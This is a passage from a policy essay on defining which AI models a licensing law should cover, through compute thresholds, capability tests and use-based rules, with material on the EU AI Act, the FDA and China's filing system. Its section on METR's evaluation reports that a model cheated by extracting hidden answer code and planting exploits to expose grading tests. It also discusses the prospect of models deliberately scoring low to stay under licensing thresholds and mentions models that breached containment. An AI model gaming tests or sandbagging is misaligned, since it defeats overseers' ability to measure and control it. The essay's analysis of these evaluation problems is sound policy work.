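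Belfield also describes how a threshold could develop into a licensing rule. Companies would begin by notifying the government of planned runs above a certain size. Later they would have to submit a safety case, and eventually they might need approval in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Belfield admits that the scheme would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

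Supporters generally claim only that compute is a good filter. Pistillo and colleagues want a threshold that triggers further scrutiny and comes with a way to update it. Heim and Koessler similarly oppose using compute to decide which precautions a developer must take. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

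A compute threshold used as a filter can make two kinds of error. It can include a model that turns out to be harmless, whose developer then pays for some unnecessary tests. It can also miss a dangerous model, which the authority may then never examine. The objections to compute are most serious when they concern missing dangerous models.

### Where compute and ability come apart

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a threshold. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the next year. Falcon had 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3 8B had 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10²³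 FLOP, or about a fifth of Falcon's compute.

That comparison is between models from different years and developers, and one developer may have had better data. A given developer, at a given time, could still get a better model by using more computing power. Heim and Koessler need only this weaker claim to support a filter that governments update often. A threshold that stays in a statute for a decade works only if the relationship between computing power and capability holds across years and companies, and Hooker's evidence is a strong objection to such a threshold.

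Distillation makes training compute a less reliable measure of a model's abilities. A small model that learns from a large model's answers can acquire some of its abilities at a fraction of the cost, and the EU's accounting rules don't count the compute used to train the large model. The exclusion is practical, because counting that compute would put many small models distilled from a single large one above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, including models far too weak to be dangerous.

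Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder for outsiders to estimate. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Developers have used this method since 2024 to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Generating the attempts takes a lot of compute but adds nothing to the original training text, so an outsider who applies the 6 × P × D formula to that text will underestimate the total. The EU's cumulative count and California's definition both cover reinforcement learning, so the difficulty is mainly in verifying how much compute a developer used.

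The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI had not published the figures. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had put its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model instead of a larger initial training run, and Epoch expected later models to use more compute again. If the estimate is right, a company's most capable model is not always the one trained with the most compute, and a threshold set between the two models' totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable GPT-5.

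### Computing power spent at the time of use

Inference, which means running a finished model to answer a question, also takes compute. Spending more compute on inference can improve the answer without changing the amount used in training. For example, a model can reason for longer before it replies, or produce many answers from which the user or another program picks the best.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice attach no duties to inference. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once might need only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute when answering. The actual reduction will vary a lot between tasks. A thousand attempts are useful for writing a computer program, because a test can show which one works, but less useful for designing a laboratory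 procedure if each attempt can only be checked by spending a week carrying it out.

Adding inference to the training count would not be enough. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A user who generates a thousand such answers to one hard question uses 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Almost 50 million users would have to do this before their total matched the model's training compute. A threshold high enough to exclude ordinary commercial use would therefore also exclude one person using a large amount of compute on one dangerous problem.

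The alternative is to regulate how companies run models as well as how they train them. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for this, covering monitoring, verification and enforcement, and concludes that the technology needed for fifteen is already in commercial use. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove the safeguards built into a model. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and gave five of them the same rating.

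Inference spending helps regulators in one respect, because the user has to pay again for every hard question, whereas a more capable model keeps its ability after training. A criminal who needs a thousand attempts per step on rented chips also leaves a record with the rental company. This protection is weaker for models that people can download and run on their own hardware.

Ansari concludes that training thresholds are useful for initial screening but are not enough on their own. Pistillo and colleagues are more sympathetic to thresholds but reach much the same conclusion, so they and Ansari disagree less in practice than their papers' titles suggest. Hooker doubts that thresholds are reliable even for screening.

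### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Training methods improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability. Using more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an improvement of about 3x a year. The 95% confidence interval was roughly five to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was then about 4x a year. Other estimates are around 6x.

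The table shows what these rates would mean for an ability that first required 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed two years later (FLOP) | Time until it needs only 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 3x | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 4x | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 years |
| 6x | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |

The exact rate hardly matters for a law with a threshold of 10²⁶, because the compute needed for an ability that only just required that much falls below the threshold almost at once at any of these rates. The rate matters a good deal for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. After two years, the compute needed for the same ability would still be just above that threshold at 3x a year, but at 6x it would have been below it for about nine months. It would reach the threshold after exactly two years at a rate of the square root of ten, or about 3.2x a year. That is well inside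 the range of estimates, so nobody can say with confidence whether the EU's threshold would still cover such a model after two years.

Over several years, even the low estimates would let equally capable models fall below the thresholds. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Belfield's figures. If the compute needed to match it fell 3x a year, a developer could do so three years later with about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. At 6x a year, it would take about 9 × 10²² FLOP, which is below even the EU's general-purpose threshold. This would be harmless for GPT-4, which few people now consider dangerous, but it would matter for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

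Ho and colleagues tracked how well models predict ordinary text, which is a narrower measure than how dangerous they are, and their data mostly predate reasoning models. Progress on a particular dangerous skill could be faster, for instance if developers could distil it from a larger model, or slower if it depended on knowledge that small models cannot hold. The gains may also help small developers less than large ones, because some methods are useful only at great scale. The estimates are best used to judge how often a government needs to check its compute threshold, which at these rates is every year or two.

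Growth in training spending has the opposite effect, because more models exceed any fixed threshold as chips get cheaper and companies invest more. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to surpass the EU's lower threshold within months. Such projections assume that investment keeps growing, and the number of companies covered may be smaller than the number of models, since one developer may release several. Still, a rule meant for a handful of frontier training runs would cover many models that are not considered frontier.

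A fixed compute threshold can therefore become too strict and too lax at the same time. By 2030 it might cover well over a hundred models that are ordinary by then, while missing a more efficient model with an ability that worried legislators in 2026. Raising the threshold would exclude the ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

The EU faces the same tension. Recital 111 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjusting the threshold to reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a smaller run can then produce the same ability, but cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leaders. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries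 will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission had listed a review among its priorities for the year, but by April the Commission had not committed to an update.

Raising the threshold fits the AI Act, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. It fits a licence less well if the licence is meant to keep a particular ability from people who would misuse it. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ in 2026 would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ by 2030. Far more than 200 models would then be above the threshold. The licensing authority would be dealing with small companies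 and perhaps universities, and compute would have lost one of the main advantages for which legislators chose it.

A high threshold is still useful even if nobody lowers it, because new abilities have usually appeared first in expensive models. Covering the largest training runs gives the government a chance to learn of a dangerous ability before cheaper models acquire it. The amount of warning depends on the same disputed efficiency rate, and the GPT-5 estimate suggests that the first model with a new ability will not always be the largest. A government would need another test for the cheaper models that follow. The EU, for example, can designate models below 10²⁵, but the Commission has to find them itself because their providers have no duty to notify it.

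## Covering models by what they can do

A capability threshold covers any model with a specified ability, however its developer trained it. It could therefore cover capable models trained with too little compute to meet a compute threshold, and a parliament can write it in technology-neutral language. But someone has to measure the ability, which requires specific tests, software and a pass mark. Much of the technology-specific detail that drafters keep out of the statute has to be settled at that stage.

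### Building a threshold

Suppose a parliament wants to license any model that could help an amateur shut down a hospital's computers. Its drafters must settle five questions. The figures in this example are invented.

1. **The harm.** They name a cyberattack that closes hospitals.
2. **The ability that would enable it.** The model can find an unknown flaw in hospital software and write a program that exploits it, without an expert's help.
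3. **The tests.** Testers give the model 50 pieces of software, each with a flaw that would take a professional several days to find.
4. **The pass mark.** The drafters consider a model dangerous if it can exploit one flaw in five, so they set the mark at 10 out of 50.
5. **An allowance for what the tests missed.** The testers may have had bad luck, too little time or poor tools, so the drafters lower the mark.

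The effect of bad luck is the easiest of these to calculate. A model whose true success rate is exactly one in five will score below 10 on 50 independent tasks about 44% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 5 cuts this to about 2%, but the law would then also cover about a tenth of the models whose true rate is only one in twenty, which almost never reach 10. No similar formula exists for the effect of testers who don't know how to get the best out of a model.

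According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, the broad definition in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 included models that someone could easily modify to perform well at dangerous tasks. Models were covered even if their developers had added safeguards. The order gave three examples of dangerous abilities, but set no tests or passing scores for them: helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

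### The AI Act's criteria and the power to designate

The EU's AI Act puts a model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines by comparison with the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, evaluators must use "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The article's only number is the compute threshold above which a model is presumed to have these capabilities. It specifies no benchmark or score, although the Commission can add benchmarks without a new law.

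The Commission can also designate a model by an individual decision, after considering seven criteria in the Act's Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmark results and other evidence of ability, including how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the annex presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
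- the number of registered end users.

Only the fifth criterion directly concerns the model's capabilities. The first three describe what went into the model, and the last two describe how widely people use it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* confirms that reach alone can be a reason for classification. The Commission could therefore designate a popular model that is much less capable than the leading ones, which a pure capability threshold would not allow.

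A scientific panel of 60 independent experts helps the Commission find such models. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must give facts and reasons, and the Commission may then decide whether to investigate. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, can evaluate a model itself if a company's documents are insufficient.

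These powers are new. The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. By its meeting on 23 November, the panel had contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment, but it was still deciding what its first work on evaluations would cover. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions no alert or designation, so it doesn't show how well the seven criteria would work in a dispute.

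### Thresholds that developers set themselves

The largest developers have set their own capability thresholds, based on particular harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy, has two levels, High and Critical, for abilities such as cyberattack and AI self-improvement. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

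Both companies applied these thresholds in 2026. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card, a technical report. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship, and in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) it named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but accepted that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

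These decisions relied on judgement as well as scores. A company that polices itself can sensibly treat a model as High because nobody can show that it is not. A licensing authority that did the same would have to defend its decision against a developer with a lot of money at stake. Such a dispute might start over a decision like the one on Mythos, because reasonable people could disagree about whether significant help for a well-resourced group amounts to the ability that CB-2 describes. A published pass mark would leave less to argue about, if a score means the same thing each time somebody measures it.

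### One model, twelve scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games. The benchmark does not test a dangerous ability, but it shows clearly how a score can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reported results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so earlier work stays available. The testers ran Astra with each harness at six settings for how much it reasons before acting.

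| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra and its training are the same in every column. If a law required a licence for any model scoring at least 50%, Astra would need one based on nine of these results but not the other three. If the threshold were 80%, it would need one only if the testers used the Provider Adapter.

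Lawmakers could specify the harness and setting in the rule, but they would have to choose which ones. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies. The higher score seems more relevant to a licence meant to prevent harm, because a determined attacker would also look for the best set-up. But the developer knows the most about which set-up is best, and a licensing law would give it a reason not to disclose that.

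OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how keeping a model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an incentive to find the best settings in July 2026 because an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done embarrassingly badly at the games. If a score above 30% had meant applying for a licence, OpenAI would have gained by leaving both settings off. A regulator would therefore need outside testers with the time and access to look for better settings.

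Scores from different harnesses are also easy to mix up. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Astra is far ahead either way, so a test can rank two models reliably even when it cannot support a fixed threshold.

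### A model that cheats

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June to measure its "50% time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). The problem here was that Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It also hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade its work.

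The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts. The last two columns show what two hypothetical legal lines would do with it.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Over a 24-hour line? | Over a 100-hour line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | Yes |

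A law could adopt METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure. That would settle which row to use, but the estimate would still be uncertain, since an interval of 5 to 40 hours includes the 24-hour line. METR's intervals are wide for other models too. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

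Whether cheating on a capability test should count as failure depends on the harm the law is meant to prevent. If legislators worry that AI could automate scientific research, a stolen answer is no evidence of whether the model can do research. But if they worry about cyberattacks, breaking into the test environment to steal the answer is close to the ability they want to measure. Drafters would need to decide which harm they are targeting before they could tell testers how to score the test.

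METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, because other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested the model was not far beyond the state of the art. But OpenAI had supplied those benchmark results and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on its confidential information. METR says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

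### Late results, costs and ceilings

A capability threshold for a development licence would have to rely on a forecast, because there is no model to test yet. For a deployment licence, test results before release may still be incomplete, and Recital 111 notes that people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market. If the developer has published the parameters for anyone to download by then, designating the model cannot recover the copies people have already made.

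Test results can also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate assessment can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. The Astra results make this plausible. An authority that tested only with the Standard harness would have to test again if the developer later sold the model with better memory. A workable licence would need to specify both the model and its software, and which changes require a new test.

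The cost of testing is a smaller objection for frontier developers than for everybody else. At ARC Prize's listed prices, the twelve Astra runs in the table cost about $359,000 in total for one benchmark, which is very little compared with a training run costing $100 million or more. But if capability alone determined coverage, a small company could not be sure it was outside the law until it had tested its model, whereas it can rule itself out of a compute threshold with simple multiplication.

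Some tests soon stop distinguishing between models. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had reached the ceiling of both ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, a security benchmark. The software developer Simon Willison gives the ExploitBench scores as 100% for Astra and 78.5% for Sol. On another security benchmark, ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. A test at its ceiling can still show that a model is above a 70% threshold, but not how far above, so it can't separate a High level from a Critical one and the authority will have to replace it.

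A model that recognised a licensing test might deliberately do badly to stay under the licensing threshold. METR observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR does not report that Sol deliberately did badly, and Sol's cheating would have raised its score if METR had counted it. But METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection, and that ordinary testing before release cannot settle the question.

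### Legal certainty

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that an unclear definition will lead some companies to comply with rules that do not cover them and others to break the law by accident. The paper suggests describing abilities broadly in a statute and putting exact criteria in an agency's regulations, which are easier to update.

In the US, that division of labour became riskier in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The paper gives the example of electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to regulate "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that these included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small. The department won in 2011 because the court deferred to its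 reading, but today a court would decide for itself which reading was better.

The phrase "high levels of performance" in Biden's order is at least as open to argument as "small". An AI agency that defined it as a score of 50% on a particular benchmark could face the same kind of lawsuit, and would have to defend a less familiar unit than horsepower. Congress could reduce the risk by expressly authorising the agency to define the term. The authorisation would have to mention tests, because a power to adjust a compute threshold might not let the agency switch to another measure.

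California's legislators tried a capability test and then dropped it. The version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many operations. The test used expected performance, so it could be applied before training finished, and its fixed comparison with 2024 meant that the bill would still cover equally capable models trained more efficiently. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version replaced this test with the $100 million cost requirement. This made the bill easier to apply, but it removed the part that would have covered capable models trained with little compute.

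### Ways to use unreliable scores

One remedy is to use several tests. Suppose that a law covers a model if any one of three tests flags it, and that each test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if each test also wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time, at least one will do so about 27% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a poor harness or a model that recognises tests could lower all three scores. Using different testers and different kinds of evidence should help more than adding similar benchmarks.

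Another approach is to compare models with each other, as the AI Act does. Fixed scores then matter less, because testers only need to run the models under the same conditions. For example, Astra's lead over Sol is obvious on the Standard harness. But comparison doesn't always work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but the estimate that counts cheating as success is more than twenty times higher. Nobody could tell from those estimates which model was the most advanced.

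A law could keep a dangerous model in a rank-based category for longer by using Brundage and colleagues' definition of a frontier system as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A model that led the field until September 2026 would then stay in the category until September 2027. The extra year would give a regulator time to study the model, but the model would still have the same abilities when the year ended.

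Whether a licensing rule covers a model could also depend on what the regulator knows, as in US chemicals law. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that under the Toxic Substances Control Act, companies need permission to make any substance that is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of existing chemicals. An AI law could similarly cover models with unfamiliar abilities and stop covering them once the regulator understood them. This would suit a licence meant to uncover unknown dangers. It would not by itself control a model whose dangers the regulator already understood, and someone would still have to decide when a new model was different enough to count as unfamiliar.

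The most practical remedy is still to use compute as a first screen and then test the models it selects. The law could also specify what happens when the results are unclear. Above the EU's threshold, the provider bears the burden of proof, so a model with one low score and one high score would probably stay covered. Below the threshold, the Commission has to justify designation, and the same two scores might not be enough. The authority therefore bears the burden of proof for a dangerous model trained with little compute, where its tests are least certain.

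## Covering AI by what it is used for

A use-based law covers AI systems according to the jobs they do, regardless of how much compute went into the underlying model or how well the model scores on tests. Such a law can cover a program that ranks job applicants but not one that suggests recipes, even if both run on the same model. Regulators of medicines and machines have worked this way for decades, and US regulators already license AI medical devices by their purpose. The weakness of this approach is that a model can cause harm before anyone offers it to the public for a particular use.

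### The AI Act's two routes to high risk

Under the EU's AI Act, a system can become "high-risk" in two ways. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the rules as they stood on 27 July 2026.

The first route covers AI systems that are themselves products regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts, or that are safety components of such products. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the legal requirements before sale. As Freshfields explains, the Act takes these procedures from existing product law. Many AI components fail one of the two conditions, so the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) stress that only a subset of AI in regulated products is high-risk. Software that only adds convenience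 or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger somebody.

The second route is a list of uses in Annex III, grouped into eight areas.

| Area | A use on the list |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance |
| Critical infrastructure | Acting as a safety component in the water supply |
| Education | Deciding who gets a university place |
| Employment | Filtering job applications |
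| Essential services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Judging how reliable a piece of evidence is |
| Migration and borders | Helping officials examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democracy | Helping a judge apply the law to a case |

Small differences in purpose determine whether a use is on the list. It includes credit scoring but not detecting financial fraud, and identifying a stranger in a crowd but not confirming that a traveller is who she claims to be.

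The "intended purpose" of a system is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider classifies its own system under the supervision of national authorities. Mondaq notes that the provider must do this before the system goes on sale, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

### One hiring tool, from model to market

Suppose a small company, Shortlist, pays for access to a general-purpose language model and builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants for employers. Shortlist would classify the tool as follows.

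1. The tool infers from its input how to produce a ranking, so it is an AI system under the Act.
2. No product-safety law in Annex I applies to recruitment software, so the first route is closed.
3. Annex III lists systems for analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The tool is therefore high-risk unless an exemption applies.
4. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Shortlist might qualify if its tool merely put CVs into a standard format. But the exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate them. Ranking applicants on their CVs does this.

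Promising that a human recruiter will make the final decision would not change Shortlist's high-risk classification. According to Mondaq, the draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to exempt them. Splitting the tool into one program that summarises CVs and another that scores the summaries would not change the classification either, because authorities would assess the two programs together.

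Shortlist must then manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep documents and logs, allow for human oversight and make the tool accurate and secure. For hiring tools, the conformity assessment is internal, so Shortlist checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the tool in an EU database without needing anyone's approval. The product route can come much closer to a licence, because an outside body can refuse the certificate that a manufacturer needs before it can sell.

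The company that made the underlying model has separate duties under the rules for general-purpose models. It could also be responsible for a high-risk system if it sells its own assistant. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat an assistant as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding hiring in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed a manager sorting applicants. If the provider clearly and consistently excludes hiring, an employer that uses the assistant to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties.

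This closes an obvious loophole, but it fits poorly with classifying AI by its use. Read literally, the draft would make many ordinary chatbots high-risk because of what people could foreseeably do with them, which is close to a test of capability. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The EU has postponed the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Pala (2026) reports that the Council adopted the change on 29 June amid doubts about whether companies and regulators would be ready. The Commission had missed its 2 February deadline for guidelines on classification, and the National Law Review adds that member states were struggling to appoint enforcers.

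The use-based rules, which were the core of the original proposal, will therefore start at least 16 months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Use-based rules need competent authorities in every member state and guidance for fields from exam marking to border control, whereas one office can supervise the few developers above a compute threshold. The delay does not show that the use-based rules will work badly once they apply.

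The Commission reviews the list every year and can add a use without a new law. The new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed.

### Medical devices: a licence for each purpose

Most AI medical devices in the United States need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before anyone can sell them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that FDA's authority depends on a product's purpose. Software is not a device if it runs a hospital's administration, or if it encourages healthy habits and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. FDA would therefore have authority over an app that diagnoses a sleep disorder but not over one that reminds people to go to bed early, even if both used the same model.

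The FDA puts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko counted the AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026.

| Route | Devices it is for | AI devices authorised |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Mostly moderate-risk devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market | 1,553 |
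| De Novo | Low- or moderate-risk devices with no such predecessor | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices, which need clinical evidence | 21 |

The total was 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices, up from 1,451 a year earlier, and 1,230 of them were for radiology. About 96% went through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to compare its device with an older one in intended use, performance and technological characteristics. A device's use therefore determines whether it needs a licence, but regulators also review its technology.

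These figures show that an authority can license large numbers of AI products by purpose when each product is narrow. A program that looks for bleeding in brain scans has one job, and doctors can tell whether it does it well. The figures are less encouraging for general-purpose systems, because Mesko found that none of the 1,614 devices used generative AI. A device that does may be authorised later, since in March 2026 FDA gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up review but is not an authorisation.

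In a discussion paper in August 2026, FDA described the difficulty of regulating generative AI medical devices by their intended use. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), these devices accept open-ended requests and perform many sub-tasks, so it can be unclear where their intended use ends, and testing every possible input is impractical. FDA is considering examining them somewhat as medical schools examine doctors, first on knowledge and safe behaviour, and then with evidence from real or realistic clinical conditions. Under this approach, a device's intended use would still determine whether it needed a licence, but FDA would have to measure its broad abilities before granting one.

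Permission before sale also doesn't cover how a device performs in hospitals afterwards. FDA can approve some changes to a device in advance, and it is paying for more monitoring. On 3 December, ECRI (2026), a non-profit that tests medical equipment, announced an FDA contract to analyse a year of performance data from AI devices in US hospitals. Its president warned that a device can do well in studies before sale but behave differently with other patients.

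### China's filing before public launch

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images and other content for the public in mainland China. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". An earlier draft required assessments for all public services (Library of Congress, 2023).

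The word "filing" suggests that a company only has to send in a form. Scholars disagree about whether that is true. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, cites Angela Huyue Zhang, who describes a registration that replaced a licence, and Matt Sheehan, who observed officials withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 mostly supported Sheehan. They described two procedures, an older algorithm registration that is largely a formality and a harder one for generative models offered to the public. In the harder procedure:

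1. The company tests its own model and submits the results, along with its test questions, a list of blocked keywords and other documents.
2. It gives the authorities accounts so that they, or agencies working for them, can test the model before launch.
3. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and tries again, possibly several times.
4. The service opens to the public once the Cyberspace Administration of China accepts the filing.

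This is effectively a licence, since the authorities can keep a service offline until they approve it. But the interviews are two years old, and the lawyers said the procedure was constantly changing.

The totals have grown quickly since then. The figures below come from Bit Wise, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest official notice.

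| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | Not given |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Applications in the last column use a model that has already gone through the national filing, so they need only a local registration. Neither column is a count of companies or models. The authorities publish only successes, and a company that does not pass can keep trying, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate.

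The numbers show that officials can process hundreds of services a year, but they are weak evidence of how well the system controls catastrophic risks. People in the industry told Bit Wise that the tests concentrated on content. The Measures require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and a model could avoid every forbidden political subject and still be very good at cyberattacks. A national standard now describes the safety requirements in more detail, but CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* expresses doubt that officials can enforce the stricter ones while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely.

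### The case for regulating uses

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that harm often depends on context. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the user will send it to customers or use it to steal passwords. Making the model refuse would block a lot of honest marketing, while an email provider that filters suspicious messages can check a message's links and sender. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences should mostly be outside the model.

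Sector regulators also know more about the context in which AI is used. ITIF's Daniel Castro made this argument against a single AI regulator in 2023. FDA's experience supports him, because judging a program that reads heart scans requires expertise in cardiology.

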